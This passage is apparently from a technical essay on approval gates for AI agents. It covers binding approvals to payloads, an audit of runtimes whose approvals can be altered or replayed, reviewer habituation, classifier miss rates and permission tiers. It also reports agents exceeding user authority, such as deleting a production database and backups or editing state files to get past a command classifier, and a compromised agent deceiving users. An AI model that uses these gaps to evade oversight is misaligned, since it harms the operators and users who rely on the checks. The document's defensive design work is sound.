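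A developer may also want to reuse approvals on purpose, to save the reviewer's time. How safe this is depends on which fields must match between the old case and the new one. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested reuse on records of past human decisions, applying an earlier decision whenever the new case matched it. For code changes, the fields that had to match included the change itself and the test results. Reuse avoided only 0.9% of reviews, and the reused decisions rarely differed from the person's. For writing suggestions, the fields covered the preceding text and the prompt but not the suggestion itself. Reuse avoided 72.0% of reviews, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the person's.

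### The precedent in payment rules

Banks have a legal version of binding. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets four requirements for the codes with which customers confirm electronic payments:

| Requirement for the payment | Equivalent for the log deletion |
|---|---|
| The payer knows the amount and the payee | The card shows the files and the directory |
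| The code is specific to that amount and payee | The approval contains the payload's digest |
| The code that the bank accepts matches what the payer agreed to | The backend recomputes the digest before execution |
| Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code | Any change to the payload stops execution |

The rule for batch payments is an even closer match for a deletion of 412 files. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) pointed out that a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. A digest solves that problem because it has the same length for two accounts as for ten thousand. Another question, EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, concerns whether the payer has to be made aware of every payee. A digest can't settle that, because it protects all 412 paths,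 including the 400 that the reviewer never looked at.

The payment rule is a weaker precedent for commands because the amount and payee cover most of what can go wrong with a payment, while a command can go wrong through its arguments, environment, account or files. A developer who copied the rule literally and tied the approval to only two fields would leave the rest open to change.

### An unchanged command with a changed effect

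The strongest objection to keeping the approved command unchanged is that the command may be the wrong thing to bind, because its effect can still change before it runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls this problem "stale consent". For example, a user approves an email to a mailing list, someone joins the list, and the same command now sends the email to one more person. The same problem can occur when a program runs a search again, fills in a default value, or follows a pointer such as "latest version".

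The paper's system, EffectGuard, does a dry run to work out what an action would do without doing it, and the user approves that result. Immediately before execution, EffectGuard checks that the effect still falls within the approved one. In a test with 1,377 valid proposals from real models, approval of the tool, the session or the arguments let a broadened, unsafe effect through in 7.8% of cases (about 107), while EffectGuard let none through. The test used four controlled environments, so the 7.8% depends on how the researchers set them up and doesn't estimate how often approvals become outdated in real use.

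Two alternatives did less well than EffectGuard. Locking the approval to an exact snapshot of the system prevented every unsafe effect but also blocked harmless actions that EffectGuard allowed. Asking the user to approve fully resolved arguments, such as the individual addresses on the list, worked well where possible, but it applied to only 49.0% of cases and still missed changes to pointers and default values.

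The log task's original `find` command has this problem because it searches again when it runs, while the manifest freezes the list of files. The choice matters if something happens between 09:06 and 09:12:

| Event after approval | Search again | Delete the listed names | Delete listed files that haven't changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restore adds 60 old logs to the directory | Deletes the 60 as well | Leaves the 60 | Leaves the 60 |
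| The billing service writes to an approved file | Leaves it, because it is now recent | Deletes it, with the new entries | Leaves it |
| Another job deletes 5 of the approved files | Deletes the other 407 | Deletes the other 407 | Deletes the other 407 |

Freezing the list prevents the worst outcome, the loss of 60 files that nobody approved. But a list of names alone does worse than a new search on the second event, so the manifest also records sizes and modification times. The simple version of `execute` would stop on the second and third events and ask for a new approval. This is safe but annoying in a busy directory, much like the snapshot lock that blocked harmless actions. The programmers can instead make the operation skip changed or missing files, and state this on the card. The stored list stays the same, and the operation can delete fewer files than the reviewer approved, but not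 more.

Doing less than the user approved isn't always safer. If the user wanted the logs deleted because they contained customers' data, a skipped file is a failure, and the receipt has to list it. If an operation moves money between two accounts, doing half of it is worse than doing none. Programmers have to decide for each operation what counts as staying within the approval.

Freezing the query makes sense when a person wants to approve a rule, such as deleting old billing logs every night, rather than a new list of files each time. That approval is a standing permission, so it needs its own limits, such as a fixed directory and a maximum number of files per night.

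EffectGuard's approach also requires a reliable dry run. Backend-built operations often have one already. For a deletion, for example, the search that produced the manifest is the dry run. An arbitrary script can't be dry-run without more or less running it.

### How ten agent runtimes bind approvals

Many developers use a runtime, a software library that runs the agent and can pause it to wait for approval, instead of writing the pause themselves. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes in 2026. They wrote a test program for each of nine and replaced the language model with a fixed stand-in so that the results would be repeatable. They inspected the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, without running it.

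Each runtime's grade for binding, which means keeping the approved action unchanged until it runs, depended on who could change the action after approval. Changes by the reviewer didn't count as a failure, because reviewers are entitled to edit the arguments. A runtime failed if anyone able to call its documented function for resuming a paused agent could change what ran. It passed partially if it resisted such changes but a program with access to its stored data could still alter the action, and passed fully if it resisted both.

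Some runtimes have more than one approval mechanism, so the results have twelve rows. The researchers could measure binding in eight of them. Three passed, one was partial and four failed:

| Runtime and version | Binding | Single use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Pass | Partial |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partial | Partial |
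| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Fail | Partial |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Fail | Partial |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before each tool call | Fail (low severity) | Pass |

The OpenAI library ties each approval to one canonical payload and rejects different arguments when the agent resumes. On resuming, LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are then in the saved conversation, and Pydantic AI takes them from a message history that the calling program supplies. In CrewAI, a later piece of the developer's code can change arguments that an earlier piece approved.

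All five results for single use are partial because the runtime keeps its record of used approvals in the same saved state as the rest of the agent's run. If someone restores an earlier copy of that state, the approval is marked unused again and the action runs twice. Storing a one-time number in a separate database would prevent this.

Passing does not rule out other weaknesses in the approval process. The MCP library passes because the arguments stay on the server, but its confirmation form can hide the difference between two payments. By the researchers' reading, none of the runtimes leaves a signed record of an approval that an outsider could verify.

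These results apply to the versions in the table. The researchers did not contact the maintainers, and a later release could be safer or less safe. A public report had described Agno's binding problem in versions up to 3.0.9, but the researchers reproduced it in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3. Over the same releases, Agno fixed a related fault that let a used approval run the same call again. Anyone relying on one of these runtimes would need to repeat the test on their installed version to know whether the results hold. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, and it tested only each runtime's documented mechanism, which a careful team can strengthen.

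The simplest way to better protect a backend-built command from changes is to keep the payload and the approval outside the runtime. The saved conversation then contains only a reference number. Someone who tampers with the conversation can swap that number for another, but each number points to a stored payload that needs its own unused approval.

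## What frequent approval prompts cost

An approval gate can fail even when its card accurately describes the command that runs, because the reviewer may click "Approve" without reading the card. Frequent prompts make this more likely. They also interrupt the reviewer, delay the agent and give users a reason to switch the gate off.

### Interruption and waiting

Anthropic estimates that developers using Claude Code face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from its permission prompts, often in the middle of other work.

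Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives a rough estimate of how long each decision takes. In its simulated day of 18 agent actions, people who were prompted to approve every action spent an average of 142.1 seconds, or about 7.9 seconds per prompt. Another group saw only the 10 actions that a model referred to them, and spent an average of 120.0 seconds, or 12 seconds per prompt. Removing 44% of the prompts saved only 16% of the time, probably because the remaining ones were harder. The participants had no other work to do, so these figures exclude the time a developer would need to resume an interrupted task.

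The agent usually waits much longer than the reviewer spends reading. In the log task, the approval came six minutes after the payload was ready, though reading the card might take 20 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a weekly deletion, but it slows a coding agent that needs dozens of approvals to finish one task. Anthropic reports that its Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The comparison wasn't controlled, and people who choose auto mode may already delegate more work. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their value.

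Supervising agents can also be demanding. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. This is a correlation, so neither can be assumed to cause the other, and approving actions is only one part of supervision.

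### How people stop reading a repeated prompt

Habituation is the fall in attention to a prompt that a person has seen many times. Most research on it predates coding agents and deals with browser warnings, installation dialogs and phone notifications. This research can explain why people stop reading prompts, but it doesn't measure how often they miss a dangerous command.

*Making & Breaking Interface Habits* describes an interface habit as a fast, automatic response to an unchanging cue. It reports tests of a choice task with 19 people in a laboratory and a notification dialog with 18 people on their own phones. People became faster and more accurate as the habit formed, and lost this advantage when the dialog changed. Such habits are useful in most software. But an approval prompt has the same layout each time and the right answer is nearly always "Approve", so people learn to approve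 without reading. When they should refuse, the prompt looks the same and they approve out of habit.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) showed people a frequent notification unrelated to security, then a single security warning. People paid less attention to the warning, as measured by their mouse movements, and were less likely to follow it. The researchers found that the effect depended on how alike the messages looked and felt, and attributed it to this similarity rather than to fatigue.

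Even at three cards a week, a reviewer may approve the log card out of habit if it looks like the coding-agent prompts they approve all day. Giving the card its own layout and page should help.

A dialog can also make people slow down. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested designs that drew attention to the most important information in a security dialog. Some only changed the dialog's appearance, while others temporarily blocked the risky choice. In one experiment, participants got used to a dialog with a field that never mattered, until it contained something they needed to know. Those whose dialog temporarily blocked the risky choice were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw a plain dialog. The block also delays harmless requests, so it suits a prompt for a rare deletion better than one that appears every few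 minutes.

People sometimes miss warnings for reasons other than habituation. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of Android permission requests in which people paid little attention and often didn't understand what they were granting. Showing fewer prompts wouldn't help someone who can't read a shell command. Many of these experiments also have the weakness that participants lose nothing by ignoring a warning, whereas at home they might infect their own computer.

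### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest test with a coding agent in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

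Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Habituation during the session may explain this decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other software, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened in a test environment. If showing fewer prompts can at best restore that early performance, reviewers would still approve about five in six dangerous commands unless the developer also changed something else.

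Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of the two caught the command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

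A person and the classifier caught 137 of the same commands, and together they caught 943. A person alone detected 13.6% of the commands and the classifier alone detected 89.0%, so adding a person to the classifier raised detection to 89.6%.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16. They tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, so adding a person helped even less than you would expect from the overall rate.

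### How far the result applies

Anthropic published the study to support a product change, and its post omits details that affect what the numbers mean. It doesn't report how many different commands were used. If there were only a few, the results cover few kinds of danger, even with 1,053 sessions. It also doesn't report whether the researchers randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the rest.

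The post also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

The testers had no project of their own at stake. Someone who noticed a destructive command might have approved it anyway because the environment seemed disposable. A developer responsible for a live database would probably refuse more often. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

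The prompts were also ordinary coding-agent prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. The log card appears much less often and lists the files, dates and directory in plain words. Both differences should help reviewers, but a mistake on the card, such as the wrong service, may be harder to spot than an obviously destructive command. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how well people would review backend-built commands, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

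No independent team appears to have repeated the study. The closest comparison is Yan's preregistered experiment, in which the main analysis was fixed before the data were collected. Participants who were asked to approve or block each of 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. This is far above 13.6%, but detection was easier in Yan's experiment because the prompts described everyday actions in plain language and 7 of the 18 actions should have been refused. Participants also seem to have judged actions more by how bad they looked than by whether they had been requested. Only 20.6% approved a public post about the user's travels, while 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airport.

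Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions. People who saw all 18 prompts approved 40.3% of the unwanted actions, while those who saw the 10 chosen by a model approved 46.1%. A third group wrote rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts each, and approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions that reached them. The last figure isn't fairly comparable with the other two, because the rules determined which actions each person saw. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much habituation.

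*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whole tasks rather than approval prompts. Only 8.6% of its 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

Anthropic's data come from real sessions, so the stakes weren't artificial. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Also, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only people who had agreed to share their data.

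Willison accepts that asking people for approval every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. The classifier's 89% catch rate may not hold for other commands. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external tests in which Anthropic's classifier missed up to 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope.

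### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many of them click through by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because reviewers who offer very different protection can have almost identical approval rates when dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous commands approves 99.90% of prompts. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands approves 99.99%, and one who never reads anything approves 100%.

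The real rate is lower than all three. Unless dangerous commands are much more common than one in 1,000, users must therefore refuse many commands for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so the same people evidently do push back when they see something worth discussing. But a plan contains many choices that a user could disagree with, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes, so the difference between 39% and 3% doesn't reflect only how much attention users pay.

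In March 2026, Anthropic gave the approval rate as 93%. Its later figure was 97%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the models may have become better at proposing commands that users wanted. Anthropic doesn't explain the change or say whether both figures cover the same kinds of users and prompts.

A developer can measure attention only with prompts whose right answer is already known. The tester study included such prompts, so it is stronger evidence of inattention than any of the usage figures.

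### Switching the gate off

Users who tire of prompts can turn some or all of them off, as well as stop reading them. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter can run almost any program, so the remaining prompts offer much less protection than they appear to.

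Users also approve everything automatically more often as they gain experience, from about 20% of sessions for new users to over 40% after about 750 sessions, according to Anthropic findings reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's account, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Some of them have therefore replaced approval with supervision while the agent works. That can be sensible for code edits, which are easy to reverse, but interrupting the agent cannot restore logs that `rm` has already deleted.

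*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files, and some reports had both problems. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Its sample consists of reported problems, so it can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval ends badly.

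Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom protect themselves in other ways. Developers who granted more autonomy approved actions without close review more often in 48 of the 77 comparisons, and autonomy was not linked to the use of other safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts. A warning or a training course is therefore unlikely to be enough to make developers review actions closely.

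Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If an approval gate offers to turn off prompts after ten approvals, it may grant permanent permission based on ten careless clicks.

The backend in the log task has no bypass setting, because only `execute` can start the deletion. But a tired reviewer can still let deletions run unchecked by approving every card unread. In some ways this is worse than an open bypass, because the records will list a named person as the reviewer of each deletion, and the company may rely on a check that never took place.

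### Hours of review for each catch

The detection rate also determines how much working time each caught command costs. If a reviewer spends *t* seconds on each prompt, a share *r* of the commands is dangerous, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those, the cost in hours is:

hours per catch = *t* / (3600 × *r* × *d*)

Suppose each prompt takes 5 seconds and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The reviewer then spends 5,000 seconds, or about 1.4 hours, for each dangerous command that appears. A perfect reviewer would catch it. At the testers' average of 13.6%, each catch takes about 10.2 hours:

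| Share of dangerous commands caught | Review time per catch |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 hours |
| 17% (early in a session) | 8.2 hours |
| 13.6% (average) | 10.2 hours |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 27.8 hours |

These times cover only the reading, not the waiting or the interruption. One in 1,000 is an assumption. If it were one in 10,000, all the times in the table would be ten times longer.

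If the same reviewer also checked every command after Anthropic's classifier, the two together would catch only 6 more of the 1,053 dangerous commands than the classifier alone. Each extra catch would take about 244 hours of review, or about six working weeks.

Careful review takes longer per prompt but catches more dangerous commands. With the interface that stated an action's combined effect, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33.2 seconds per request and refused 75.8% of unsafe requests. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer working this way would spend about 12.2 hours per dangerous command caught, close to the hurried reviewer's 10.2 hours, and would catch more than five times as many. However, the comparison combines two very different studies, and nobody could stay that attentive for 1,000 prompts in a row. Total review time would also be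 over six times as long, so careful review is realistic only when there are few prompts.

Spending 10.2 hours of review to catch one dangerous command is worthwhile if the command would have destroyed a live customer database, but not if it would have deleted a temporary file that the agent can recreate in a second. If the gate required approval for only a tenth of the commands, including every dangerous one, the review time per catch would fall to about one hour, even if the reviewer became no more attentive.

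## Deciding which commands need a person

Showing a reviewer only a tenth of the commands works if that tenth includes the dangerous ones. The backend can't identify which commands are mistaken, but it can usually determine how much damage each would do if it were, so it should use that potential damage to select the commands that need a person's approval.

### Four questions about a command

The backend can answer four questions from the payload and its own records:

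- **Reversibility:** could staff put everything back as it was?
- **Reach:** would the effect go beyond the agent's own working folder, to a live service, other people or another company?
- **Sensitivity:** would the command reveal confidential data to anyone who doesn't already have it?
- **Target:** did the user identify the object, and does exactly one object fit?

A backup makes a command reversible only if it covers every affected item and would survive the command. In the 2026 PocketOS incident, which Ji and colleagues cite, an agent reportedly working on a staging environment (a test copy of the live system) deleted the company's production database and the backups of the same storage volume. That deletion would have counted as reversible under a rule that checked only whether a backup existed.

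If the target is uncertain, the backend should return the request to the agent so it can ask the user. A reviewer who reads "clean up the old one" may not know which object the user meant either. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents that acted on phrases like this changed the wrong object about three times in four.

Once the target is settled, a simple rule can set the tier. A command that is reversible, stays in the workspace and reveals nothing runs automatically. One problem sends it to one reviewer, and two or more send it to two reviewers. A separate list names operations that the gate always refuses. For six operations on the billing server, the rule gives these results:

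| Operation | Irreversible? | Reaches beyond the workspace? | Reveals confidential data? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the last 200 lines of a log, with customers' details masked | No | No | No | Automatic |
| Restart the billing service | No | Yes, payments stop briefly | No | One reviewer |
| Delete old billing logs that have no backup | Yes | No | No | One reviewer |
| Remove a column from the live database | Yes, restoring a backup would lose newer payments | Yes | No | Two reviewers |
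| Send logs to an outside support company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two reviewers |
| Delete the live database | Yes | Yes | No | Refusal |

An operation's tier depends on the current facts as well as its name. If a separate backup covered all 412 old logs, they could be deleted automatically. If the backend couldn't mask customers' details, a reviewer would have to approve reading the log.

Amazon Web Services recommends similar tiers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Read-only operations run without approval, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, though a company's policy may still require only one reviewer.

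A second reviewer helps less than you might expect from simple arithmetic. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of bad commands, the two together catch 84%. But people who read the same card may miss the same mistake, and each may rely on the other. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's answer, and ideally knows something the first doesn't. For the database change, one reviewer could be someone who runs the database, and the other someone who knows why the user asked for the change.

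Refusal means the backend never creates a card. A staff member who needs to delete the live database can do it from their own account. The need is rare, so the inconvenience is minor compared with the damage one careless click could do.

### Why fixed rules should set the tier

A language model could also judge how risky a command is, but text that misled the agent could mislead this second model if it reads the same material. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to determine the final result, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check again. The rules can also use circumstances such as the time of day or an unusual number of requests, so a third log deletion within an hour might go up a tier.

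The safest way to use a model's opinion is to let it raise the tier but never lower it:

final tier = the stricter of (tier from the rules, tier from the model)

If the model is wrong, the worst result is an unnecessary card or refusal, but this arrangement can't reduce the number of prompts. To reduce them with a model, a developer has to let it approve some commands alone and accept that it will sometimes approve one that a person should have reviewed.

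Claude Code checks fixed "deny" and explicit "ask" rules before it consults the classifier model, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that "deny" rules hold even in the mode that bypasses prompts, and that no mode automatically approves `rm` on certain critical paths.

The agent must not be able to edit the rules that govern it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that a settings file inside a project can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode, which matters because an agent can often write to the project's files.

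Some systems learn from the user's past answers. *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents, inferred from a simulated user's 95% approval rate that the user wanted fewer check-ins. It then skipped plan approval for low-risk plans, but still required a check-in for security-sensitive paths, whatever the user seemed to prefer. That exception is essential because a user who has stopped reading the requests could just as easily have a 95% approval rate.

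Fixed rules give wrong results when the facts they use are wrong. If a test server becomes a live one and nobody updates its record, the backend will assign the wrong tier every time. The backend should record which facts it used so that staff can trace such errors.

### Standing permissions with limits

AWS points out that with a standing permission, a person decides once, when granting it, instead of judging each later command. AWS recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, resource or pattern of values, keeping a record, and letting people revoke the grant. It advises against wildcard grants, which allow every future use of an operation.

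Many products offer only "Always Allow" for a whole tool, so permission to search one folder also covers every other folder the tool can reach. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash to replace this with permissions limited to stated places and effects. It describes a tool call as φ = (i, o, s, E), where *i* is where the data come from, *o* is where they go, *s* is whether they are sensitive, and *E* is the set of effects, such as reading or deleting. An earlier permission φ′ covers the call only if every part fits:

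φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, s ⊑ s′ and E ⊆ E′

The symbol ⊑ means "no broader than". If the user has allowed reading in one folder, a call to read another file there runs without a prompt, but a call to delete that file requires one because E′ doesn't include deletion. For calls outside the permission, ConLeash offers progressively broader options, such as one file, its folder or the whole project. Users can also write prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside a project to external recipients.

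On a benchmark of 984 partly synthetic sequences of calls, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that overstepped. In a replay of 50 real sessions from six developers, 291 calls went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and "Always Allow" caught none.

The replay favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's definition of a boundary. They acknowledge that auto mode checks for commands that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has authorised before. This difference can still matter, as in one session where an agent working on project A deleted a folder in project B and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary local file operation.

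The researchers then tested ConLeash on 16 people, who each did three tasks with it and three with ordinary prompts. Participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% who chose "Always Allow" with ordinary prompts. Existing permissions covered 41.9% of tool calls, so those calls needed no prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

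The study shows that people will use limited permissions and that these reduce prompts, but not that people choose the right limits. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and people with that habit might pick the widest option for the same reason. Li and colleagues argue that security improved because every permission had a limit, but a very wide limit protects little.

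ConLeash uses a language model to describe each call, which takes 4.69 seconds. It then applies fixed rules to reach a decision, which takes 8.2 milliseconds. If the model describes a call wrongly, ConLeash may request approval unnecessarily or miss a problem. It also doesn't support time limits such as "allow for today".

A backend that builds the command can avoid the model step, since the request already has typed values. A standing permission for the log task might be:

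```
operation         delete_old_logs
service           billing
older_than_days   30 or more
files per night   at most 10
expires           2026-12-31
```

The 412 files built up over 122 days, so a normal night should add three or four. A limit of 10 allows for some variation, while a request to delete hundreds of files would still go to a reviewer. Operations that need two reviewers shouldn't be eligible for standing permissions.

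### Classifiers and ambiguous requests

Claude Code's auto mode decides in three steps, as Anthropic described it in March 2026:

1. Tools that only read, and commands that match the user's own "allow" rules, run immediately. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would permit almost any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them through version control.
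3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it runs a second check that includes reasoning before the decision. The second check reduced false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a sample of 52 overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't clearly authorised the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

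When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, but a scripted run ends because nobody is there to approve the action.

The first independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts about server and software maintenance in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

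Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. When the expected command was unavailable, agents sometimes edited a file that recorded the system's state. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Neither the 81% nor Anthropic's 17% measures auto mode's miss rate in ordinary use, though other work has cited the 81% as if it did. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because they deliberately tested ambiguous requests. The 17% comes from 52 actions that someone had already refused or flagged, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues describe both of Anthropic's rates as coming from production traffic, but only the other rate, 0.4%, does.

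AmPermBench also tested the version available in April 2026. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more context, including whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on synthetic attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Those attacks were malicious, so the improvement may not carry over to ambiguous requests like "delete the old one".

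The most useful result for someone designing a gate is that a classifier judging only shell commands can't stop an agent from making the same change by editing a file. In the log task, the agent can't get around the gate this way because its account can't write to the log directory or the configuration.

### Trial runs that can be undone

A classifier that reads only a command's text can't determine what a script inside it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes Caper, which runs the command before deciding. Caper first saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's project. It then runs the command with the network off, withholds the output from the agent, and records what happens.

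A short report lists changed files, attempted network connections, the output, and any passwords or other protected data the command read. A language model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result without running the command again. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

In one test, a user asked for a database update with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, so Caper blocked the command and undid the change. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the update.

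On SABER, a benchmark in which the obvious way to do a programming task causes harm, 6.7% of 682 tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of the other systems. Caper wrongly blocked a command in 1.0% of the safe versions.

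Observing effects helped most by reducing false blocks. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with observation, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, a rate that would soon drive users to turn the system off.

One of the six systems was auto mode, run with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a GLM model as the agent, so the comparison tests auto mode's design and not the models that Anthropic's customers use. Caper used the same two models, which makes the comparison fairer. The researchers ran each task only once.

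An allowed command takes only about half a second of extra sandbox time, and a blocked one takes 1.5 seconds. Approvers take a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without the report.

Caper can't recall a message that has left the container by restoring a snapshot, so the network has to stay off or lead to a stand-in that records requests. Some programs act only at a certain time or when a later command runs, and one trial won't reveal those effects. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it. Caper leaves direct file edits to other checks.

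This method is harder to use on a live server. While a trial runs on the billing server, the service keeps recording payments, and restoring a snapshot of the whole disk would erase those records. A trial on a copy avoids this, but the approved command then has to run again on the live server, where its effects may differ. The effect of `delete_old_logs` can already be predicted from the manifest without a trial. Trial runs are more useful for scripts and builds in the agent's own workspace.

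### Approval of a whole plan

A single approval can also cover a plan with several steps. Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the user approves the plan, although, according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier can still allow some commands before then. Users reject plans far more often than individual prompts, partly because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes.

A plan lets the reviewer judge the approach and the order of the steps, which can be hard to see from separate cards. For the full disk, a plan might be to measure disk usage, delete old billing logs and measure again. But it doesn't specify which files the agent will delete or what it will do if the deletion frees too little space. Approving "free up disk space" could seem to allow deleting the invoice archive.

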